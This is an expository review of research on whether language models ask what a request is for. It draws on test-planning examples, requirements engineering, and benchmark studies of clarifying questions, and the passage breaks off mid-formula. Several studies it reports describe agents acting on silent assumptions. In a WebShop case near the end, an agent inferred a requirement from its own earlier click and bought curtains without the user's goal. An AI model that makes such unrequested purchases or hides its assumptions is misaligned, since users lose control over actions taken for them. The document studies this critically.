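# Whether language models ask what a task is for when the request does not say

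## What is missing when a request omits its purpose

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and they can now write software, reports, designs and plans on request. People often ask for a whole piece of work in a sentence or two. They usually name the thing they want but often don't say what they will use it for, so the model must either find out or work without knowing.

The *artefact* is the thing a request asks for, such as a test plan, a report or a program. The *goal* is the result the work must bring about, including what the model has to deliver and when the work counts as done. The *purpose* is the decision, use or problem that the result serves. Suppose a manager asks for a two-page summary of a supplier's contract. A summary that helps the board decide whether to renew will focus on price and exit clauses, while one that helps a new employee run the contract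 will focus on delivery dates and contacts. An *underspecified request* lacks information needed to tell a right result from a wrong one. The manager's request is underspecified because it omits the purpose, even though its goal is clear.

Much of the research concerns *agents*, language models that work in steps, using tools such as search, files and a command line. The *harness* is the software that feeds the model context, runs its tools and carries its messages to the user. To test whether agents ask questions, experimenters often use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person who gave the task and answers the agent's questions. In *LHAW*, a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the simulated user the original task and the deleted details. They instruct it to answer only questions about those details and otherwise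 to tell the agent to use its best judgment.

### Goal, context and constraint

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of information that a request can lack. For *AM-Bench*, they started with complete instructions for 48 computer tasks and wrote variants of each task that leave one kind either missing or ambiguous, meaning open to several readings.

| Kind | What it covers | Ambiguous variant | Missing variant |
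|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Final state, deliverables, requirements for completion | A request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary | The request identifies the file and names no deliverable |
| Context | Inputs, sources and working details | A sales-report task refers to "available sources" in place of the authoritative one | The task gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report |
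| Constraint | Permitted actions, access rules, things to preserve | A scheduling task forbids clearly secret material but describes profile tools as resources for the job | The request contains no ban on access |

When wording is ambiguous, the model can compare the possible readings or offer them to the user as a choice, but it has to get missing information from somewhere other than the wording. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information, and they count inputs (which file, which database) as a fourth kind. Huang and colleagues use the word for both ambiguous wording and missing information. The wider sense is more convenient because people leave both sorts of gap.

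### Why much of the evidence on purpose is indirect

That table has no row for purpose. Huang and colleagues define the goal as the deliverable and the conditions for completion, and Pu and colleagues define it in almost the same way. They come nearest to purpose with the example "Write the summary", which leaves open, among other things, whom the summary is for.

An agent that isn't given a goal does not know what to produce, and may stop or return something visibly unfinished. If it is given the goal but not the purpose, it can finish the manager's summary, satisfy every stated condition and still hand over two pages that do not help with the decision.

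Most experiments remove the goal of a request or something more specific, rather than its purpose. Experimenters have a good reason for this, because it is much easier to delete a deliverable or a data source and check for the right one than to score whether a result served its use. Huang and colleagues scored 20,160 runs, which is feasible only when a program can check the outcomes. Even *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which tests how well models interview people about planned software, removes only details. Its annotators kept the software's core functions in the opening request and removed the particulars that an interview would normally bring out. If a model carries on when the deliverable is missing, it will probably carry on when the purpose is missing too, but that is an inference from a related case.

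The closest work to a direct test is on the *XY problem*, in which a person asks about an attempted solution instead of the problem behind it. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the engine is rattling alarmingly. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 such questions, about a fifth of them from real question-and-answer sites and most of the rest generated from how-to articles. The strongest models scored 0.75 to 0.92 for answering the literal request but only 0.33 to 0.71 for addressing the intended one.

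This is good evidence that models miss purposes an expert could infer, but it covers only questions that rest on a mistaken idea of how to solve the problem. The manager with the contract has made no mistake. The researchers also scored a single reply, so a model had no chance to ask and then use the answer.

### Four possible responses

Huang and colleagues list three ways an agent can respond to missing information: look for it, ask the user, or proceed on an interpretation. Proceeding covers two different responses, because the model may or may not tell the user its interpretation, and this matters a great deal to the user.

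*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) introduces its topic with a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. The model can ask what the picture is for. This is a *clarifying question*, an explicit request to the user for information the task depends on (an agent double-checking its own work does not count). It can investigate, for instance by finding the catalogue's page layouts in a folder the user has shared. It can draw the picture and mention that it assumed a cookery magazine, which is a *stated assumption* that the user can correct in one line. Or it can make the same guess without saying so, which is a *silent assumption*. The user then has to work out from the picture, with its pancakes in focus and its table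 blurred, that the model assumed anything. In a long task, the guess may also affect later steps. Pu and colleagues warn that an agent that silently fills in a missing detail can carry out the wrong steps, with cascading consequences.

The purpose also determines which other questions are worth asking. M R and colleagues point out that "What are they eating?" and "What wood is the table made of?" both settle something the user left open. But a model told that the picture is for the catalogue can skip the first question.

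### Why people leave the purpose out

First requests are often incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 56% of the opening instructions in a sample of 100 coding sessions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), 176 of the 203 reworded research queries studied contained information absent from the first version. Neither figure measures how often the missing information was the purpose.

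Sometimes the purpose seems too obvious to mention. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) discusses a person who wants a toast for a friend's retirement party. If the helper knows the friend and has been to many such parties, the person can just say "write a retirement toast," because the helper already knows the occasion, the audience and the tone. A model given the same words has none of that context, and the person may not notice because the request feels complete to them.

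Others have not worked out the purpose yet. In the model of writing that Subramonyam and colleagues borrow from psychology, a writer first defines the audience, the purpose and the tools, then alternates between planning, drafting and reviewing. Someone who writes the toast herself can hardly avoid that first step, but if she delegates it, she can say only what she wants and see what comes back. Subramonyam and colleagues treat this as reasonable, because thinking a request through takes effort and a model trained on many toasts will probably return an adequate one.

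A person may also settle on a method so early that they pursue it instead of their original purpose. Yerukola and colleagues classified the misconceptions in their real forum questions. Attachment to a fundamentally wrong approach was the largest group, at 43 to 59% depending on the source, compared with 25 to 32% for lack of a necessary concept.

Some people cannot put their purpose into words, at least at first. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, interviewed specialist librarians about how they handle enquiries and described four levels of need. A need begins as a vague dissatisfaction, becomes a conscious but rambling description, then a formal statement, and finally what Taylor called the compromised question, which the enquirer has recast to fit what the library's files seem able to deliver. The librarian hears only this last version. One request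 for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to concern a broad company proposal on commercial aviation.

Most of the librarians considered "why does this person want the information?" critical to a successful search. Taylor added that people who cannot define what they want can often still discuss why they need it. If that holds for requests to language models, the purpose may be one of the easier things to learn by asking. The evidence is professionals' accounts of their own practice, and Taylor acknowledged that no quantitative data existed.

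Subramonyam and colleagues offer a general account of these difficulties. They use the term *gulf of envisioning* for the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. The term builds on two older ones from interface design, the gulf of execution (the user cannot work out how to make the system act) and the gulf of evaluation (the user cannot interpret what the system did). They divide the gulf of envisioning into three kinds of not knowing.

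- In the *capability gap*, the person does not know what the task should be. Someone who asks for a one-page version of a two-page text may not have decided which points to keep.
- In the *instruction gap*, the person does not know how to tell the model what to do. Wording that a human would take in the same spirit can produce quite different outputs.
- In the *intentionality gap*, the person does not know what to expect back. Having gone straight from a wish to a finished text, they have no plan of their own to compare it with.

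The intentionality gap makes an omitted purpose hard to correct afterwards. A user who never decided what the toast had to achieve will also have trouble seeing that it does the wrong thing. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such users to rely too heavily on the model and fixate on its first draft.

Their account is theoretical, based on cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, and the sensitivity to wording they describe is that of 2023 models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core design problem. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) extends the idea to agents, reporting that the gulf reopens at every step where the user must intervene. The spreadsheet tool included aids for formulating a task, but these assumed that users knew their goals, which they may not.

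### How asking why finds missing requirements

Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system must do, faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Requirements Engineering Magazine*, van Loenhoud, Lauenroth and Steiger warn them that clients rarely state their real problems or goals. Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a family of methods for uncovering these. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey of the field, defines a goal as an objective the system should achieve, at any level from "serve more passengers" down to delivering an acceleration command to a train on time. Asking *how* to achieve a goal leads to more concrete goals below it, while a purpose is a goal higher up, reached by asking *why*.

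The higher goals supply a test of completeness. Let R stand for the requirements, As for the assumptions about the system's surroundings, D for the known facts about its domain and g for a goal. The requirements are complete with respect to g when

R, As, D ⊨ g, while R, As, D ⊭ false.

The goal must follow logically from the requirements, assumptions and facts taken together, and these must not contradict one another, because a contradictory set would prove any goal. This test cannot be applied without a stated goal, so a list of requirements with no stated purpose can look complete simply because there is nothing to check it against.

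van Lamsweerde demonstrates this on a document about train control for the rapid transit system of the San Francisco Bay Area. One goal in it is that no train should enter a closed gate. Why not? Because no train should ever run onto a switch, the movable section where tracks divide, while the switch is in the wrong position. With that parent goal on paper, the original one is plainly not enough. Trains could respect every closed gate and still reach a wrongly set switch whose gate happened to be open. So a second rule must hold: the gate stays closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position. That rule was missing from the first set of goals, and together the two rules provably secure the parent goal.

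Van Lamsweerde's survey supports such methods with worked cases and industrial experience, much of it his own. The methods also depend on somebody being able to answer. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that Weber built with a coding assistant, acting as developer, user and subject expert at once. Her specification for a report to students called for a checkbox for each grading criterion. The assistant built exactly that, and the tests passed. It became clear only when the report was in use that the grade-review meetings needed feedback students could read.

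Asking "why" might have revealed the missing requirement, since the checkboxes were a means of getting readable feedback. But Weber would have had to both ask and answer the question. Weber and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", and conclude that when a requirement is tacit, building a version and reacting to it now takes less effort than specifying it in advance. In their case, one rebuild took minutes.

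## Why a test plan or a design depends on what it is for

Suppose someone sends a language model only the request "Write a test plan for our checkout service". A checkout service is the part of an online shop that turns a basket into a paid order, and a test plan sets out what testers will examine and how. The person hasn't said what the plan is for. They might need it because the company has to decide in two days whether to release a new version, because an auditor wants to see how the company checks its payments, or because the service charges some customers twice and nobody knows why.

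### Three plans for one service

*What Is a Good Test Case?* (Kaner, 2003) defines a test as a question that a tester asks of a program. How good the question is depends on what the tester needs to learn. Kaner lists twelve objectives for testing, which often conflict. For example, a team that wants fewer help desk calls may gain more from getting one particular printer to work than from fixing a rare crash that corrupts data, and a team concerned only with lawsuits over injuries can ignore that crash.

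According to Kaner, a manager deciding on a release wants to know how much of the product the testers have covered, how much remains and how serious the known problems are. Two days won't be enough to test everything, so the plan has to rank the work. The testers would start with whatever changed in the new version and with the most common ways of paying, and would make sure they can go back to the old version if the release goes badly. They would skip any test that the service has passed in every recent version, because they would learn almost nothing from another pass. After two days they would stop and report what they had not tested.

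The plan for the auditor would keep those repeated tests. Kaner describes testing for a regulator as covering whatever the regulation covers and nothing else. The plan starts from the list of rules and includes at least one test for each. The testers also record who ran each test, when, and on which version, so that an outsider can check the work later. This plan would test an obscure rule about showing tax on receipts, but it might not include a test for an annoying fault in the discount codes.

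To explain the double charges, a tester would first look for what the affected orders have in common, then list possible causes. Customers may have pressed the payment button twice. The shop's software may have waited too long for the payment company's reply and sent the request again, although the first one had gone through. Or the bank may show a temporary hold beside the real charge, so that customers see two entries but pay only once. The tester then needs tests that distinguish between these causes, and could, for example, delay the payment company's reply on purpose and count the charges. Each result determines the next test, so the tester can't write most of the plan in advance.

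Work that is central to one of these plans can be a waste of time in another. Kaner puts troubleshooting out of scope when the objective is to estimate a product's reliability, since the testers then need to count distinct failures but not explain them.

### What a generic plan would miss

A model that receives only the one-line request will probably write what such plans usually contain, and current tools suggest roughly what that is. Playwright, an automated website testing tool, includes an agent that explores an application and writes a test plan for it. The documentation gives "Generate a plan for guest checkout" as an example of a clear request. The user also supplies a sample test and can add a product requirements document. The user could state the plan's purpose in the request or the requirements document, but Playwright's documentation does not suggest this. SharedContext's *Playwright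 Test Planner*, a third-party copy of the agent's instructions, calls for scenarios that cover normal use, edge cases and error handling. Each scenario must assume a blank starting state, and testers must be able to run the scenarios in any order.

For the checkout service, the result might look like this:

| Typical content | Release in two days | Audit | Double charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest buys one item by card | Essential | Needed if a rule covers it | Probably passes and explains nothing |
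| Declined card, empty basket, invalid postcode | Mostly too minor to affect the decision | Needed only where a rule covers them | Beside the point |
| Every scenario starts from a blank state | Convenient | Convenient | Hides faults that depend on an earlier attempt |
| Sections on risks, roles and schedule | No use unless the schedule fits the deadline | Look right, but link no test to a rule | Little use |

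The release manager could use this plan after cutting most of it, provided that someone on the team knows what to keep. The auditor would recognize the headings but would also need to know which test covers which rule, and the plan doesn't show that. The plan is no help with the double charges, and it could do harm, because a team could run every scenario, see them all pass and conclude that the service works while it is still charging people twice.

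A document is *plausible* if it has the form and content that readers expect of its kind, and *fit* if its readers can use it for what they need. An experienced reader can judge plausibility from the page alone, but judging fitness requires knowing what the document is for. Michael Bolton, a software tester who writes on the DevelopSense site, makes a similar distinction in *“Should Sound Like” vs. “Should Be”*. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which differs from what it should be. Bolton adds that the same criticism applies to many test documents that people write, because scripts are easier to show to a manager than thinking about risk.

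The right design also depends on what it is for. Suppose the request is "Design a dashboard for our warehouse." A shift leader who has to spot a stuck order within a minute needs one large list of late orders and an alarm. A director who is deciding whether to open a second warehouse needs costs and volumes over several years, but no alarm. If the company wants to show investors what it plans to build, the figures don't have to be real. A generic dashboard, with a row of totals above a few coloured charts, would look professional in all three cases. It would probably serve the investors quite well, but the shift leader would struggle to spot a stuck order with it.

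### The argument that planning matters more than the plan

Some testers object to generated test plans even when the content is right for the job. In *Once Again*, another DevelopSense post, Bolton argues that test planning matters mainly for what happens in the tester's head. While working out what to test, the tester learns how the product behaves and where it is likely to break. He sees a test strategy as a set of ideas that guides the tester's choices, and the document records only some of those ideas. "It's the mapping, not the map, that's the important bit," Bolton writes. If a team has a machine produce the document and then considers the planning done, its testers miss what they would have learned by planning.

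Maaret Pyhäjärvi, who has 27 years of experience in testing, reaches a similar view from reading other people's plans. *Well, did AI improve writing test plans?* (2024), on the Visible Quality blog, describes a one-page format that supports Pyhäjärvi's own best planning but has produced some of the worst plans Pyhäjärvi has seen when other people used it. A good plan also needs an owner who gets colleagues on board and keeps to it as the project changes. Pyhäjärvi found that people whose plans had always been weak could now blame the model that wrote them when a reviewer objected.

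Automated tests are small programs that check other programs. In a January 2026 post on the ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann writes that people know such a test works because someone has seen it fail. A programmer who writes the test before the feature sees it fail first and then pass once the feature exists, which is a small experiment. A model that writes tests for finished code skips this step, and all the tests pass from the start. Seemann considers these tests "mere ceremony" if no person engages with them.

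A generated test for the checkout service might buy one item and confirm that the order total is correct. It would pass even if the service charged the card twice. Seemann's remedy is to break the code temporarily and see whether the test fails. If a programmer made the service charge twice, this test would still pass, showing that it checks the wrong thing. Seemann would also accept having the model write the tests first, if a person reviews each step, or having a person write the tests and the model write the code.

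A model that asked about the double charges could write a test for them, which the programmer could then check as Seemann suggests. This would not satisfy Bolton, because the tester would have a better document but still wouldn't have done the thinking. A clarifying question does make the person think about why they want the plan, but it doesn't teach them how the payment code behaves.

Bolton and Pyhäjärvi rely on long experience rather than measurement, and they don't compare testers who planned by hand with testers who started from a generated plan. *A Comparative Study on ChatGPT and Checklist as Support Tools* comes a little closer to that comparison. In that 2025 study, 42 students got similar testing results with ChatGPT, with a checklist and with both, but they often engaged only superficially with ChatGPT's responses. The learning argument is also stronger for some purposes than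 for others. Investigating the double charges means understanding the service. An auditor needs complete and correct records, and what the person who compiled them learned matters less.

### ChatGPT as a tester in 2023, and what testers have tried since

The testers' dispute over language models began with a conversation that Jason Arbon, who builds AI tools for testers, had with ChatGPT in 2023. It concerned one multiple-choice question about testing boundary values and ran to almost 9,000 words. Arbon judged the responses better than what he would have added himself. Bolton and his colleague James Bach spent about 40 hours analysing the conversation and related experiments. They rated ChatGPT's performance as mostly poor, and often spectacularly so, in *Response to “Testing: Bolt-on AI”* (2023) and a companion report.

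They also listed fifteen recurring faults, which they called syndromes. The first is "incuriosity", meaning that the model avoids asking questions or seeking clarification. Bolton and Bach wrote that a real testing expert would have refused to pick an answer from the list and begun with questions. Arbon did get better answers by prompting for them, but only because he knew enough about testing to see what was wrong with the earlier ones.

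Bolton and Bach's evidence on incuriosity was always limited, and it is now dated. They started from one conversation that they felt someone had published to provoke them, and they noted that the faults appeared in some responses but not others. One fault they listed, the inability to accept pictures, no longer applies to current models.

Bolton and Bach's later work has mostly tested reliability. In *What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?* (2025), they report that Bach asked ChatGPT 4,080 times to produce simple test data in a standard format, and that 57% of the attempts failed. Bach also tested 60 times whether models would repudiate their own answers, which GPT-3.5 did much more often than GPT-4o. In *Serious Data From Testing LLMs* (2025), Bach gave four models a text containing four recipes and had them retrieve the ingredients for an apple pie, using two prompt styles and three randomness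 settings. None of these experiments counted clarifying questions, so they don't show whether models are still incurious.

Bolton and Bach do accept generated output when little is at stake, there isn't much of it and checking it is easy. When more is at stake, they accept it if qualified people examine it in detail. A generated plan for the checkout release might get that kind of examination, but it would use up part of the two days.

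### How researchers have scored generated test plans

In *Automated test plan generation using large language models*, Haldar and Capretz (2026) studied requests almost as bare as the checkout one. Five models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test plans for three open-source applications: OrangeHRM for personnel management, ZenCart for online shops, and Spring PetClinic, a demonstration program for a veterinary clinic. Each model received the application's name and a link to its public code repository as context, but did not read the code. Haldar and Capretz deliberately provided this little context because test managers often have to draft a plan before detailed requirements exist.

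They scored the plans in four ways. They began by checking the plans against the sections of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, an international standard for test documents. When the prompt only named the standard, the plans covered 38% of its sections. A prompt that spelled out some key sections raised this to 77%, and one that listed every heading raised it to 100%. (The published breakdown doesn't quite match the lowest figure. It shows 35 sections and marks 18 as covered, which would be 51%.)

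The perfect score means that the models wrote something under each heading they received. Those headings included the context of testing, the stakeholders and the risks to the project, where a human author would explain what the plan is for. The models had been told nothing about these subjects but filled in the sections anyway. The complete plan was also not the most useful one. Haldar and Capretz found that it did not reliably link the application's main functions to test cases, so they used plans from the middle prompt to run the tests.

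They ran those tests by hand. A test passed if the function it described existed and worked, and failed if the model had invented it. Across the five models, 59 of 67 tests passed for OrangeHRM, 42 of 52 for ZenCart, and only 27 of 64 for PetClinic. One failed test was for adding a new vet, which the program does not allow. Haldar and Capretz suggest that tests for the two real products passed more often because more documentation about those products exists, which a model may have learned from in training.

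For the third score, they compared each plan's estimated testing effort with the size of the application, expecting larger programs to need more work. Llama 3.1 estimated 60 hours for PetClinic, which has about 1,600 lines of code, but 28 hours for OrangeHRM, which has about 207,000. The fourth score came from standard readability formulas. Mistral's plans scored as the easiest to read and Llama's as the hardest.

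None of the four scores could measure whether a plan served its project's purpose, because the projects had no purpose beyond the study. A plan could contain every section, describe only real functions, give a sensible estimate and read well, and still be useless for finding the double charges. This is clearest in the effort estimates, which ranged from 42 to 84 hours for ZenCart, the application closest to the checkout example. One tester has about 16 working hours in two days. Testing a whole shop takes longer than testing its checkout, but the models also had no deadline to plan for.

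The models' test plans also differed in focus. Given the same full list of headings for OrangeHRM, GPT-4o concentrated on the personnel modules, Gemini also covered connections to other software, and Mistral emphasised technical components and security. Haldar and Capretz attribute this to each model's bias in choosing a focus. Each choice might suit some project, but these choices look like silent assumptions about what the plan was for, and a reader who saw only one plan would have no reason to notice the assumption.

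A study at Mozilla, *Using LLMs to Bridge the Gaps in QA Test Plans at Firefox*, came closer to measuring fitness. Pangas, Mujahid and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the description and intended test scope of each of eight new features, along with three earlier Mozilla test plans as examples. The model wrote 25 test cases per feature, and the lead engineer responsible for testing that feature judged them.

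| Engineers' judgement | Test cases (of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New, valid and relevant | 54 | 27% |
| Valid, but already in the team's plan | 101 | 50.5% |
| Invalid | 29 | 14.5% |
| Unsuitable for another reason | 16 | 8% |

The smallest group is the most relevant here. These cases were most often rejected because they tested performance, for example under different network conditions, when the team was only checking whether the features worked. Pangas and colleagues describe such tests as useful but outside that phase of the work. Only people who knew what the plan was for could have rejected them. Some of the invalid cases had a similar fault, such as six tests for one feature that covered Firefox on Android phones when the team was testing the desktop version.

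The model at Mozilla had far more information than the models Haldar and Capretz tested, but the two studies used different measures, so they don't show whether the extra information produced better plans. The Mozilla study recorded engineers' opinions of the tests rather than the faults the tests found.

### When a generic plan is good enough

One could argue that standard documents have standard purposes, so the type of document already gives a model enough information. The Mozilla study gives this some support. Mozilla writes a test plan for every new feature, in much the same way each time, and half of the generated cases matched ones that the engineers had already written. When an organisation has a settled practice and the model has examples of it, a request rarely needs to state the purpose.

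The reply fails for "test plan" in general. Kaner and Bach wrote the workshop notes *Rapid Test Planning* (2001) partly because they were dissatisfied with an earlier standard for test documents. They advise teams to find out who will read the documents and what those readers will do with them, and then to write a one-sentence mission. In one of their examples, the documents help the team find bugs in the current version, delegate work and track progress. In another, they have to support maintenance for at least ten years, train newcomers and provide an archive for regulators or courts. Both sets could follow the same standard. Kaner and Bach call following a standard "empty at best, anti-productive at worst" unless it helps to meet such needs.

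A more persuasive reply is that a draft can prompt people to discuss what the request left out. The manager sees a three-week schedule and says, "but we release on Thursday," which gives the model the deadline. Similarly, the missing requirement for Weber's grading application emerged only once a version was in use. At Mozilla, an invalid test case led the engineers to consider a valid way of stress-testing the browser's history. *Fuzzy ideas for fuzzy problems* (2023) describes generated ideas as worthwhile only when checking them takes little enough effort and the consequences of being wrong are small enough.

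Whether a draft's wrong assumptions get corrected depends on who reads it. A manager who knows about the Thursday deadline will see at once that a three-week schedule is too long. If the manager forwards the plan unread to a contractor, nobody raises the problem, because the contractor has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. This is more likely with a long plan, since few people read one closely enough to notice what it leaves out. A draft is more likely to be corrected if it opens by stating its assumption, such as "This plan assumes a routine release with no fixed date." The manager can correct that line without reading the rest.

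One objection is that many plans are written mainly to be filed. James Whittaker, then a test director at Google, looked at the dozens of plans his teams had written and saw mostly "dead test plans", which people consulted a few times and then abandoned as the project changed. Pyhäjärvi concedes that people who write plans only because a process requires it now write them more efficiently. If nobody will use the plan, a model wastes the user's time by asking what it is for.

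This holds when the user knows that the plan is a formality. A model can't tell that from the request, though, and the auditor's plan also goes into a file, where someone may read it carefully years later. Whittaker also drew a different lesson from the dead plans. In *The 10 Minute Test Plan* (2011), he describes giving teams ten minutes to plan the testing of an application, so they would have time only for what mattered. None finished, but after about 30 minutes most had what Whittaker judged to be 80% of a plan, chiefly lists of what the software does. A model can now write the long version in less time than that, so people can get a plan with little effort and without asking whether it is worth having.

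## Whether models notice that the goal is missing and stop

A model that summarises the manager's contract without asking what the summary is for may not have noticed that anything was missing, or it may have noticed and carried on. The summary could look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. An instruction to ask whenever something is unclear can help a model that already notices gaps, but it does little about a gap the model never notices.

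Researchers can't directly observe whether a model has noticed that the goal is missing, but they can ask it whether the request is clear, look for a signal inside the network, or read the reasoning it writes while it works. These methods sometimes give different results, partly because a model may spot a problem when told to look for one but miss the same problem while busy with a task.

### Recognising ambiguity on request

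*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models first labeled each question as ambiguous or not. They also answered the same questions, and a judge model checked whether each response contained a clarifying question.

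The models' accuracy at labelling the ambiguous questions was often 60 to 80%, but when they had to answer, they almost always did so directly instead of asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so for at most 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The evidence that the models detected the ambiguity is weaker than these figures suggest. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones, and several models overused that label, applying it to more than half of the clear questions. GPT-4 did the opposite, scoring about 90% on clear questions and 15 to 27% on ambiguous ones. The labelling prompt also described what to look for, so the results show what the models could recognise when prompted, not what they noticed while answering. The models tested were also from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation, well behind current ones.

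When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46 to 55%, but the models asked even less often. The passages seem to have acted as a cue that the question had an answer. Su and Cardie suspect that training also contributes by rewarding useful-looking answers more than admissions of doubt. The result matters for agents because they usually have plenty of material to read.

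Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied impossible questions, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which has no value. In models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated impossible maths and code questions from answerable ones before the model began its reply. The models often answered the impossible ones anyway. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how often the models flagged impossible questions, while random changes had no such effect. The pattern was almost unrelated to the one behind refusals of harmful requests, so they conclude that the models recognise the problem but that recognising it does not reliably lead them to stop. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) uses similar methods to find small groups of neurons that respond to ambiguous questions.

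These results may not apply to missing goals. The wording of a request can reveal an impossible cotangent or an ambiguous question, but *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that it gives no such sign when information is missing. For example, "summarise this contract" does not indicate that a board will read the summary.

### Acting on a task that reads "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the missing goal obvious by replacing every copy of the task description with "xxxx". They left the history, the current observation and the operating instructions unchanged. They tested 400 moments at which an agent had to choose its next step, taken from earlier runs in the text-based environments ALFWorld (a simulated household), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The prompt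 told each model to write out its thinking and then either take an action or ask the user a question. Each of five models responded ten times to each moment.

| Model | Acted in ALFWorld | Acted in ScienceWorld | Acted in WebShop | Actions where the model acknowledged the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% | 1.3–2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% | 91.9–95.8% |
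| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 36.3–84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 44.3–96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 48.5–92.6% |

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, was much less likely to ask for the task when the history suggested an obvious next step. In ALFWorld, it acted in 99.7% of its responses in such situations, as when the agent had picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, but in only 28.9% when an object or a destination was still undecided. The contrast was similar in ScienceWorld (60.2% against 1.8%) and smaller in WebShop (100% against 89.2%). The model seems to ask when it can't tell what to do next, but seldom when only the purpose of the work is unclear.

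Liu and colleagues had a judge model check which actions depended on the missing details, because acting without those details may be defensible. The models were in the middle of a job, the history gave some evidence of what the job was, and many next steps do no harm. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the gap in 920 of its 960 actions, and all 920 depended on details it didn't have. In ScienceWorld the share was lower, at 60.8%, so some of the actions there can be defended on these grounds.

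It holds less well for a purchase. In one WebShop case, the agent had already selected grey on a page selling curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was not stated. Its only evidence of what the user wanted was the agent's own earlier click, but it reasoned that grey must have been a requirement because there was no other reason to have clicked it, and it bought the curtains.

The acknowledgement figures for GPT-5.6-Sol are hard to interpret because the model returned so little analysis, a median of 106 characters compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-5.6-Sol may not have noticed that the goal was missing, or it may have noticed in reasoning that nobody outside the company can read.

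Because users don't type "xxxx" as a request, Liu and colleagues also ran whole tasks with partly damaged descriptions, and gave the full description to any agent that asked for what was missing. In 82.2% of 2,250 runs, the agent never asked, though often it didn't need to. In ALFWorld, for example, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 90.0% of runs without asking, compared with 94.7% with the full descriptions.

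ScienceWorld gives clearer evidence of a real failure. Damaging the task description there could remove a rule, such as which box to choose for a substance that melts above 150°C. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, although asking a question would have restored the rule. It failed 62 tasks with the damaged description that it had passed with the full one, and in 59 of them it had not asked.

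### How fine-tuning can make the task matter less

Liu and colleagues suggest that training may teach agents to rely on the situation instead of the task. Developers often *fine-tune* an agent, which means training an existing model further on recorded examples of successful work. Suppose a recording shows a shopper choosing a colour and a size and then buying the product. A model can predict the purchase by checking the product against the task or by continuing the usual sequence. Both methods predict it equally well, so nothing in the training favours checking the task.

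To test this, they fine-tuned seven open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on runs with complete task descriptions. They tracked *attention*, the weights that set how much each piece of the input contributes to the model's response, and averaged the weight on the task's words across all layers. Over 800 training updates, attention to the task generally fell and attention to the current observation rose.

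Less attention to the task doesn't prove that a model ignores it, because later parts of the text can carry the same information. So Liu and colleagues kept the situation fixed and replaced the task with one that made the recorded next action wrong. For example, if the recorded shopper chose blue, the new task might ask for red. They then counted how often the model still chose the recorded action.

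This error became more common in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld it rose from 1.0% to 18.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. Training on examples that restated the task before each action didn't prevent it. One model trained this way correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put a phone in a drawer.

The effect is real but limited, since the models usually did change course when the task changed. The final error rate was below 25% in 17 of the 21 combinations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs instead of copying recorded ones, produced a similar pattern in the one small model tested. Liu and colleagues offer these findings only as a possible explanation for the "xxxx" results, since they could not observe how the commercial models were trained.

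Their proposed remedy, *Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood* (TPNLL), changes what fine-tuning penalises. Negative log-likelihood measures how unexpected a text is to a model, with higher values for less expected text. For each training example, TPNLL computes it twice for the same recorded response: once with the real task (L_real) and once with a similar but different task (L_other). The ratio of the two,

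ρ = L_other / L_real,

shows how far the prediction depends on the task. At a ratio near 1, the model finds the response about equally likely whichever task it sees. A higher ratio means that the response fits the real task better. The training loss is then

loss = L_SFT + λ × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ),

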